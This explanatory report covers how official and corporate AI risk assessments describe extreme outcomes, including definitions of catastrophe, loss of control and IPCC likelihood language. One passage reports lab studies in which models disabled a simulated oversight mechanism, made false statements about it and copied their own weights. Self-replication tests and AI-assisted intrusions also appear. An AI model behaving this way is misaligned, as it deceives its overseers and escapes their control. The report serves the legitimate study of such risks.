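# How reports on AI capabilities and risks describe extreme outcomes

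## What is a tail outcome, and which reports describe one?

A tail outcome is one that is far from typical, very severe, and either unlikely or of unknown likelihood. Examples include an attack with a biological weapon that an artificial intelligence (AI) system helped to make, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people find it hard or impossible to regain it. Governments, scientific panels, AI companies and forecasters all publish reports on AI capabilities and risks. Most of this material concerns ordinary results, such as a model's test scores or how often people use it for fraud, and a smaller part concerns tail outcomes. Many reports also give high-end outcomes, meaning the upper end of a range of projections, such as the fastest plausible growth in AI capability. These need not be harmful, and harmful tail outcomes can occur without fast growth.

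### Risk and the shape of a distribution

Safety engineers usually define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) traces this definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. The paper contrasts it with the definition in ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives and so includes opportunities as well as losses. A company that follows ISO 31000 could list both a product delay and a mass poisoning in the same risk register.

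The UN climate panel (IPCC) has a looser definition. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) define risk as "the potential for adverse consequences". They ask the panel's authors to give readers some sense of the nature and degree of the uncertainty, but do not ask them to put a number on the likelihood. They call a harm that is certain to happen a trade-off, not a risk.

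One likelihood and one severity are rarely enough, because the same kind of event can turn out in many ways. A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes with the chance of each. Take an invented accident with a 90% chance of killing 100 people, a 9.9% chance of killing 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million. The median is the outcome in the middle of the distribution, with half the probability at or below it. Here it is 100 deaths. The mean is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its chance:

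- 0.9 × 100 = 90
- 0.099 × 10,000 = 990
- 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000

The total is 101,080 deaths, although no version of the accident kills close to that many people. This total is about a thousand times the median, and about 99% of it comes from the outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The tail of a distribution is its far end. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are common enough to dominate the average, as in this example. Wealth has a fat tail and human height does not, so one billionaire in a stadium can multiply the crowd's average wealth, while the tallest person barely changes its average height.

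Fat tails make some common reporting habits misleading. An analyst who gave the range of deaths up to the 99th percentile would stop at 10,000 and leave out the outcomes that account for nearly all of the mean. Experience is also unreliable, because someone who watched 100 such accidents would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the largest outcome. Without seeing it, they would calculate an average of about 1,100 deaths, roughly a ninetieth of the true figure.

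The mean also has a weakness. If the analyst raises the smallest probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the mean doubles and the median stays at 100, yet the analyst could find hardly any evidence to distinguish those two probabilities. A decision arguably should not rest only on a mean that depends so much on one guess. But using the median alone amounts to treating 0.1% as zero, which is also a guess.

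### Small, unknown and unlisted

Real reports on AI seldom give exact probabilities like those in the invented accident, and the phrase "low-probability event" can describe three quite different states of knowledge.

Sometimes the probability is small and known. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of liver damage from a new drug. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they only need to measure how often the drug causes it.

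Sometimes people can name an event but have no sound basis for giving it a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Carpenter and colleagues quote a US government exercise that comes close to it, in which insurers must estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological attack on Atlanta but not how likely the attack is.

Sometimes nobody has thought of the event at all. Carpenter and colleagues call this radical uncertainty, a term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, and argue that it is the central difficulty with advanced AI. They sort all possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events out of the third group. Until someone imagines an event, nobody assigns it a probability, which in practice has the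 same effect as assigning it a probability of zero.

A word such as "unlikely" means something different in each case. For the drug, it refers to a measured rate. For a named event without a record, it expresses somebody's judgement, which may be a good one. It cannot be applied to an unlisted event, although a statement that overall risk is low also covers those events. The easiest mistake is to treat "this has never happened" as "this is improbable". Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

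Developers can act on an unknown probability without inventing a number for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets new AI laws, describes treating some models as having crossed a capability threshold (a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards). OpenAI did this even without direct evidence that the models had crossed it, because it could not rule this out.

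### Why harm can be non-linear

Writers on extreme outcomes often call AI risk "non-linear", meaning that a small increase in a cause can produce a much larger increase in its effect. At least three mechanisms can make the risk non-linear.

Feedback is growth that causes further growth, as would happen if AI systems helped to build better AI systems. A quantity that grows by 10% a month roughly triples in a year, while one that grows by 20% a month increases almost ninefold. A modest disagreement about the monthly rate therefore becomes a large one about the quantity's size at the end of the year.

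In a cascade, one failure sets off others. Suppose each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures. One initial failure then leads to an average of two failures in total, including the first. If each failure causes an average of 0.9 more, the total is ten, and at 0.95 it is twenty, though these two rates would be hard to tell apart by looking at a single failure. At a rate of one or more, the expected total is limited only by the number of systems that can fail.

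Harm can also jump when something passes a limit. A river just below the top of a flood wall does no damage, but a few more centimetres flood the town. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that analysts of AI have to ask how an adverse event starts, and also how large the harm is and what form it takes after "a critical barrier is breached".

All three mechanisms can give a distribution a fat tail, but none of them makes disaster likely. Feedback can also reduce a risk, as when an early accident leads people to take more care, and most cascades die out. Readers learn little from a claim that a risk is non-linear unless the writer names the mechanism and gives some reason to think it is strong.

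### The kinds of report

Six kinds of document supply most of what the public can read about extreme outcomes from AI.

- International assessments collect published research for governments. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose catalogue of threats runs from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control.
- AI companies publish system cards and risk reports. A system card covers one model and comes out at or near its release. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from all of a developer's models, including those it uses only internally. In both, the company that built the models is grading them.
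- Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. They often measure uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with other tools. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise of 2024 in which researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference. Such a result concerns what one generation of models could add. It gives no probability that anyone will attack.
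- Expert surveys collect opinions about probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put 24 risks to 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study had three rounds.
- Scenario studies tell the story of how events might unfold, step by step. Some writers attach a probability to the story and many do not.
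- Investor prospectuses, the documents with which companies offer shares to the public, list things that could go wrong for the business. The companies' lawyers draft these lists partly as protection against later lawsuits, so they tend to be long, with little indication of how likely any item is.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A reader who moves from one of these documents to another will keep meeting the word "catastrophic", and its size changes on the way. The lowest bar is in state law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law that California passed to regulate the most powerful AI models, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must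 involve the model in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes the loss of millions of jobs and harm that builds up one person at a time, however large the total.

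New York now has almost the same wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which also excludes falls in the value of shares. The governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Another law firm's note, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), explains that the original act used the term "critical harm" and set a higher threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured. California's threshold also fell, from more than 100 people in an earlier committee analysis by the California State Assembly. Lowering the threshold can only raise the probability of a "catastrophe", even though it doesn't make any model more dangerous.

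OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a company policy from April 2025, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the legal definitions and mentions more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage. The newer document acknowledges that the older policy may define catastrophic risk differently, and OpenAI (2026), in announcing the newer document, called the older policy the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The older wording may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the *Preparedness Framework* to its newest model on 1 September.

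The table compares these definitions with the one in the Delphi study. The last column shows whether the invented accident described above meets each death threshold, assuming it meets the other conditions.

| Document | People | Money | Other terms | Chance of a "catastrophe" in the invented accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, text from AGORA | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Single incident; listed kinds of model conduct | 100% |
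| RAISE Act as amended, New York State Senate | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Single incident; listed kinds of model conduct | 100% |
| Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Single incident | 100% |
| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition | 10% |
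| Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | Or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation; late 2025 to late 2030 | 0.1% |

One accident and one set of beliefs about it give 100%, 10% or 0.1%, depending on whose definition a reader applies.

The definitions also don't rank neatly from mild to severe. A disaster that killed 10,000 people and did little economic damage would be severe harm under OpenAI's policy but fall well short of the Delphi study's death threshold. A loss of $150 billion without casualties would be catastrophic in the Delphi study but, on a literal reading of "hundreds of billions", not quite severe under OpenAI's policy. Dividing the money threshold by the death threshold gives $100,000 per death in the Delphi study and about $100 million per casualty in OpenAI's policy. Nobody wrote these thresholds as exchange rates,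 but a roughly thousandfold gap suggests that the losses of money and of life that count as "catastrophic" are not equally bad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors of their own scale "might not be equivalent".

The same problem affects the probabilities. The Delphi experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carry on as they are. Saeri and colleagues also cite an earlier forecasting tournament, in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. One person could consistently hold both views, because a $100 billion loss within five years is enough to count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, while the tournament figure covers only human extinction.

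Even within the Delphi study, readers cannot simply combine the probabilities. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but if all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. The answer is presumably somewhere in between, since Saeri and colleagues note that their categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would plausibly belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The researchers also describe the percentages as averages of what experts believe, not as calibrated real-world frequencies.

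Under the two state laws, a risk must be "foreseeable and material", but neither law gives a number for those words, so there is no percentage to compare.

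## How do international and government assessments describe the worst cases?

Like the two state laws, the *International AI Safety Report* gives no number for the likelihood of its worst cases. It describes how loss of control, a biological attack or a serious cyberattack could come about, and how good the evidence is. The probabilities it does include are about the speed of AI progress. Other official bodies use different methods, which leave out other things.

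### Who writes the report, and what governments can change

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK also provides the secretariat and has agreed to continue until the report has a permanent international home (UK government, 2025). The rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), call for up-to-date syntheses of the scientific literature and an open process, except where governments need confidentiality. The UK government modelled these rules partly on the IPCC.

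Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so any of them can refuse to accept a sentence. In the AI report, the writers decide the final text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for the second full edition. A team of more than 30 people drafts the text, and outside specialists read early versions. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then review a consolidated draft. The writers take up comments "where appropriate". A government can argue that a passage on loss of control is too alarming or too mild, but it has no vote on the wording.

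The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, left companies out of its review to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the first full edition in January 2025, and OpenAI joined them for the second. The United States, where most of the leading models come from, had a nominee on the government panel in 2024 and 2025 but is not among the 29 countries on the 2026 list.

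The interim report had an annex called "Differing views", where panel members could record objections that remained after the Chair and secretariat had tried to reach consensus. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, used it. He objected that the tone was excessively negative and that policymakers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked for more on human rights and on the effects of AI on education and democracy. Nobody recorded an objection that the report played down extreme outcomes. Neither full edition lists such an annex in its contents. Their main text describes disagreements between "some experts" and "others", usually without naming or counting them.

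### Three threats from 2024 to 2026

The table compares the wording of the interim report with that of the second edition.

| Threat | May 2024, Bengio | February 2026, Bengio and colleagues | How the 2026 edition treats the likelihood of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Broad consensus" that current AI lacks the capabilities; experts disagree about how plausible it is | Current systems still lack the capabilities; expert opinion "varies greatly" | A range of opinion, in words |
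| Biological weapons | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | Developers "could not rule out" that new models might help novices | No number and no range |
| Cyberattacks | No "substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | "Strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI; effect on overall scale and severity uncertain | No number and no range |

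The January 2025 edition, which came between these two, contains the most specific statement about loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of subjects that AI safety researchers ought to work on, quotes it. Some experts considered loss of control over the next several years "implausible", some considered it "likely to occur", and others saw it as a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because it could be so severe.

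The February 2026 text describes two groups of experts instead of three. Some consider such scenarios implausible, and others think them likely enough to merit attention given their severity. The text no longer separately mentions experts who think loss of control "likely to occur", and it drops the reference to the next several years. These changes may reflect a shift in opinion or only a wish for a shorter sentence. Readers can't tell which, because neither sentence gives the number of experts who hold each view. The later text adds that some experts give credence to outcomes as bad as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity".

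Bengio and colleagues give three conditions rather than a probability. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the access to do so. They found early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratory studies. Models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. Models still failed at other steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025, so their statement that "current" systems lack the necessary abilities applies to the systems of that year.

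A reader could turn the three conditions into a probability by multiplying the chance of the first, the chance of the second given the first, and the chance of the third given both. The result is 12.5% if each chance is one in two, and about 0.01% if each is one in twenty. A tenfold disagreement about each chance becomes a thousandfold disagreement about the result, which may be why the writers do not attempt the calculation.

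The evidence on biological weapons changed more. In 2024, the few available studies did not clearly show that AI helped people obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than the internet did, although Bengio added that large-scale future threats had "scarcely been assessed". In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) began a series of short "key updates" between editions. It named biological risk, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems as three areas where recent advances had created new challenges.

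The 2026 edition reports that one model did better than 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. It also describes an uplift study in which models without safeguards substantially helped people with harmless stand-ins for weapons work, whereas earlier studies had found small effects or none. Bengio and colleagues explain that the evidence remains thin because laws and treaties limit what researchers may test or publish, and governments classify much of the relevant data. Several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they "could not rule out" that a model would help a novice, but that phrase could describe a 1% chance or a 90% chance. Even a firm estimate of that chance would not show how many people would try or whether practical obstacles would stop them.

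Cyberattacks have the longest record of real cases. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish. Here they do use graded words for likelihood when explaining past trends. They judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, and consider its contribution to the rise in data theft limited. They name attacks on critical infrastructure as a possibility but do not estimate how likely a major one is or how much damage it would do.

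### Four paths to 2030

The second edition covers high-end outcomes with a set of scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental economic body. Each scenario describes the state of AI in 2030 and has a historical parallel.

- If progress stalls, AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they still invent facts and need a lot of human support. The parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960.
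- If progress slows, they are useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own errors. Antibiotic discovery slowed in this way once researchers had made the easier finds.
- If progress continues, they complete many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month, with people giving only high-level direction. The parallel is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years.
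- If progress accelerates, they match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and can revise their own strategic goals, though they mostly lag behind in physical work. DNA sequencing sped up like this between 2000 and 2020.

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and Bengio and colleagues do not rank them because they find "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. Nobody has claimed that each has a 25% chance, though an unranked list can give that impression. The scenarios describe only AI ability, and none includes a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues do not give a probability of loss of control for any of them, even though they expect automated AI research to bring loss-of-control scenarios closer.

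The assessments report probabilities for something close to the OECD's fastest scenario. In a pilot study, researchers asked forecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed in the next few years, so that two years would bring as much progress as 2018–2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. This figure is presumably for the superforecasters, since the experts' median was already higher. None of these numbers is the probability of the OECD's fastest scenario, because AI progress could triple in speed and still leave systems short of human ability in 2030.

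The computing power that developers use to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. According to the chapter's key points, it could grow 125-fold by 2030, but according to the main text, it would grow roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. A minister who read only the key points would see a projection about 25 times lower than the one in the main text. The two figures seem to apply the same trend over three years and over five, since 5³ is 125 and 5⁵ is 3,125.

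Projections also go out of date quickly. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio (2025) added a note about them. The model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had thought out of reach until recently. He warned readers that AI had gained abilities since his colleagues wrote their risk assessments.

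### Other official methods

For each risk in the UK's *National Risk Register*, the public version of a classified government assessment, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version once they have discarded highly unlikely variations. They then place the scenario on a grid with five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five levels of impact, the highest of which begins at just over 1,000 deaths.

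The invented accident in the previous section had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people. Under this method, officials could reasonably discard that outcome as highly unlikely and plan for 10,000 deaths, even though the larger outcome accounts for most of the average death toll. If they kept it, the grid would put it at the same top impact level as 10,000 deaths. The grid suits planning for hospital beds and emergency supplies, where the aim is to prepare for something bad that might well happen, but it is much less useful for comparing catastrophes. The 2023 edition left AI off the grid because it treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem.

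The US Congress asked for an assessment of the largest threats when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, responded in 2024 with *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They assessed AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and expected the overall risk to rise over the following decade. The evidence for these six threats is uneven. Geologists can use craters to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but no comparable record exists for AI.

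In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, also at RAND, asked the narrower question of whether AI could cause human extinction. They started from extinction and worked backwards through three routes: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate. They concluded that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed, but that they could not rule it out. An AI system would also need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, deceive or persuade people, and keep running without human maintenance. This approach gives governments specific things to watch for. The report does not estimate a probability either, and by design it excludes disasters short of extinction, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity.

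The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models and tracks how their abilities change. Bengio and colleagues report its 2025 results on tasks an AI system would need to complete to copy itself without help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating such tests over several generations of models can show a danger approaching. The tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to, so they cover only the first of the three conditions for loss of control.

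Loss of control is especially hard to assess because official documents define it differently. The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 includes cases where people passively hand over control. Bengio and colleagues focus on cases where AI systems actively undermine control and regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the literature on AI nor the experience of other safety-critical industries offers enough support for a clear, shared definition that people can act on. Yet the European Union's code of practice already requires companies to assess this risk.

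On likelihood, the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* repeats the sentence from the *International AI Safety Report*, so their agreement is not independent evidence. How to assess the risk is still a research question. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from July, again lists "loss-of-control risk assessment" as a research priority, separately from testing AI systems and predicting their wider effects.

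The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to produce yearly summaries of the evidence. Its remit is broader than that of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio and colleagues narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so that the two would complement each other. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council amend the text by a two-thirds majority, to win political support. Two-thirds of the council could then have softened or deleted a sentence about extinction that the scientists wanted to keep, a power that no group has over the *International AI Safety Report*.

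### Should an official assessment give probabilities?

One reason not to give a probability is that the evidence is limited. Nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control, the laboratory studies involve artificial situations, and much of the biological evidence is secret. The 2026 edition, as quoted in Computer Weekly, concedes that such gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim". A figure such as 4% would make the risk seem far better understood than it is, and newspapers would repeat it without the caveats.

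A second difficulty is that the probability of an extreme outcome depends on how people respond to the risk. Bengio noted in the interim report that experts often disagree because they expect different responses from society, not only because they expect different technology. An expert might give a low probability because they trust governments to act, and a government might then treat that low probability as a reason not to act.

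These are better reasons to distrust a single number than to give no estimate at all. The interim report's glossary uses the safety engineers' definition of risk, which combines severity and likelihood, so a description of severity alone covers only half of it. Bengio and colleagues write in 2026 that governments commissioned the work so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks. An official with a fixed budget cannot do that without some view of likelihood, and will have to guess if the report does not supply one.

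Readers will make different guesses about how likely the worst cases are. One may take "some experts consider such scenarios implausible" as permission to ignore the subject, while another sees the word "extinction" in a government-backed publication and assumes that the danger must be considerable. Seoighe's objection to the interim report seems to be an example. The text gave no probabilities for him to dispute, so he objected to the impression of likelihood that its tone created. To prevent such inferences, the second edition warns that including a risk "does not necessarily imply" that it is likely or severe, but the warning gives readers no other basis for judging.

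The second edition is also inconsistent about how much evidence a number needs. It gives figures of 20% and 8% for a tripling of AI progress, based on a pilot study, although that question has no precedent either. If a small survey is good enough there, a survey on loss of control would seem to be good enough too, with the same caveats. The survey would not need to produce a consensus figure. It could show how many experts chose each of a few broad bands, much like those in the *National Risk Register*, and ask separately about outcomes with and without strong safeguards. Proportions would then replace "some" and "others", and a change between editions would reflect a change in opinion, whereas now it may reflect only a change in phrasing.

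The larger obstacle is probably that a survey of this kind would need an agreed definition and a date. An expert who counts a gradual handover of decisions to AI will give a higher figure than one who counts only a system that resists being switched off. The writers would have to choose one event and keep to it in later editions, but so far the definition has changed along with the evidence.

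## What do readers understand by "unlikely" and "low"?

If an official assessment of AI did estimate likelihoods, it would probably express most of them in words, as the IPCC has done for climate change since 1990. Researchers have studied how IPCC authors choose these words and how readers interpret them.

### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC uses calibrated language, meaning words tied to fixed ranges of probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules that the panel's authors followed in their fifth and sixth assessments, including one scale for confidence and another for likelihood.

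Confidence is a judgement about how well founded a finding is. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula turns the two grades into a level, and the level is not a probability.

Likelihood is a probability, and each term covers a fixed range.

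| Term for a probable outcome | Probability | Term for an improbable outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | At least 66% | Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very likely | At least 90% | Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Extremely likely | At least 95% | Extremely unlikely | At most 5% |
| Virtually certain | At least 99% | Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

In the middle of the scale, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and "more likely than not" means above 50%.

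A fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six, so a six is "unlikely", and anyone can say so with very high confidence. A new theory about ice sheets might deserve only low confidence because few people have tested it, but that would not make it improbable. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore want authors to use likelihood terms mainly where confidence is high or very high. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they do not know. They encourage authors to give numbers for the tails of a distribution where possible, and descriptions elsewhere.

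Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, records complaints that authors applied the rules inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, recommend in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* basing confidence ratings for climate policy research on systematic reviews, so that readers can trace how authors reached the ratings.

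Governments have also used the rules on calibrated language to slow the approval of IPCC summaries, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in an academic book on the panel. In 2021, for instance, Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to the word "dominant" because it was not a calibrated term. This problem would not arise for the *International AI Safety Report*, since governments have no vote on its wording.

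### Why "unlikely" sounds like doubt

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, tested the IPCC's low-probability terms in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. They preregistered all eight, filing their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 301 UK residents completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…" with either "It is far from the river" or "It is close to the river". 91% chose the reason against a flood when the phrase was "unlikely", but only 21% did when it was "there is a small possibility". Yet people gave the two phrases similar probabilities, 19% and 15% on average.

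Participants also imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist commented on a temperature rise of 3°C. When the scientist called it "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others and 15% thought the scientist agreed. When the phrase was "a small possibility", 22% thought the scientist disagreed and 34% thought the scientist agreed.

A second experiment, with 481 people, included a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise. When participants had to name an "unlikely" rise, 60% chose a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Most participants understood the graph, and those who correctly answered all three test questions about it chose values that no model had produced as often as everyone else.

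The effect was largest in the third experiment, in which 414 people read newspaper headlines and estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with each forecast. In a forecast of warming in Australia, replacing "unlikely" with "a small possibility" raised the average estimate by 1.17 standard deviations, a very large effect for a change of a few words, and raised the perceived strength of the evidence by 0.77 standard deviations. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the effect on perceived agreement was only 0.21 standard deviations, and the effect on perceived evidence was not statistically significant.

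In the fifth experiment, 802 people each read one of four statements about warming of 3°C, all attributed to the IPCC.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| "Likely" not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

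Juanchich and colleagues suggest two reasons for these results. The first is that people in conversation often use "unlikely" to correct someone who has claimed too much. In an earlier study, speakers more often called a 30% chance "unlikely" after hearing an estimate of 50%, and "a chance" after hearing an estimate of 10%. Readers may therefore assume that a scientist who writes "unlikely" is contradicting somebody. In the second experiment, 46% of those who chose a value outside the models thought that the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 30% of those who chose a value inside them. The second suggested reason is that people also use "unlikely" for outcomes so extreme that no data support them.

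The wording does not always matter this much. In the sixth experiment, with 873 people, the wording had no clear effect on perceived agreement or evidence when the projected warming came from a high-emissions scenario. The four statements in the table left people about equally concerned, but in the sixth experiment "a small probability" worried them more than "unlikely" did.

Participants guessed how many scientists agreed, so the experiments show how much the wording changed their guesses but not which guess was closer to the truth. For IPCC findings, the higher guess is probably more accurate, because IPCC authors are supposed to use likelihood terms mainly where confidence is already high. Juanchich and colleagues recommend using phrases such as "a low probability of severe drought" for outcomes that have scientific support and reserving "unlikely" for claims that readers can safely disregard.

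The effect of "low" depends on the sentence around it. With "the likelihood is low", 86% of participants in the first experiment chose a reason why the flood would not happen, but with "there is a small probability" only 43% did. Nobody tested "the risk is low", the kind of phrase Anthropic and other AI developers use to rate their models. Its form is closer to "the likelihood is low", so it may well draw attention away from the disaster in the same way. Officials may also read such phrases differently from the UK public, and Juanchich and colleagues say researchers still need to test policymakers and climate scientists.

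### How sea-level reports handled the ice sheets

Better wording doesn't help much when scientists have no probability to express. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) reviews how IPCC authors dealt with this problem between 1990 and 2021.

Scientists understand fairly well how the ocean expands as it warms, and can give that part of sea-level rise a probability distribution. The contribution from ice sheets is harder to estimate. Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. Warming could destroy these shelves, and researchers disagree about how quickly the ice sheet could then break up. Kopp and colleagues call this ambiguity, meaning that several distributions are reasonable and analysts cannot agree how much weight each deserves.

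The first three reports treated ambiguity as low probability. The 1990 report called rapid disintegration of the ice sheet within a century "unlikely". The 1995 report said that a lack of knowledge limited the ability to quantify the risk, and in the next sentence judged its likelihood to be low. The 2001 report called major ice loss this century "very unlikely". None of the three included rapid ice loss in its projection tables.

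By 2007, observers had seen changes in the ice that existing models could not explain. That year's report gave no estimate of the likelihood of faster ice loss and excluded it from the totals. A column heading and the nearby text mentioned the omission, but a planner copying the numbers could easily miss it. Some users noticed, and British scientists added their own high-end scenario in 2009.

In 2013 the IPCC gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise, with a caveat that an ice collapse in Antarctica could add up to several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on these figures and had no IPCC author on the team. Four took the "likely" range to have a 90% probability and one took it to mean 66–100%, while the IPCC authors meant about 66%. If sea level is equally likely to fall above or below the range, reading 66% as 90% cuts the apparent chance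 of a rise above the range from 17% to 5%. Four of the five teams considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as its reason.

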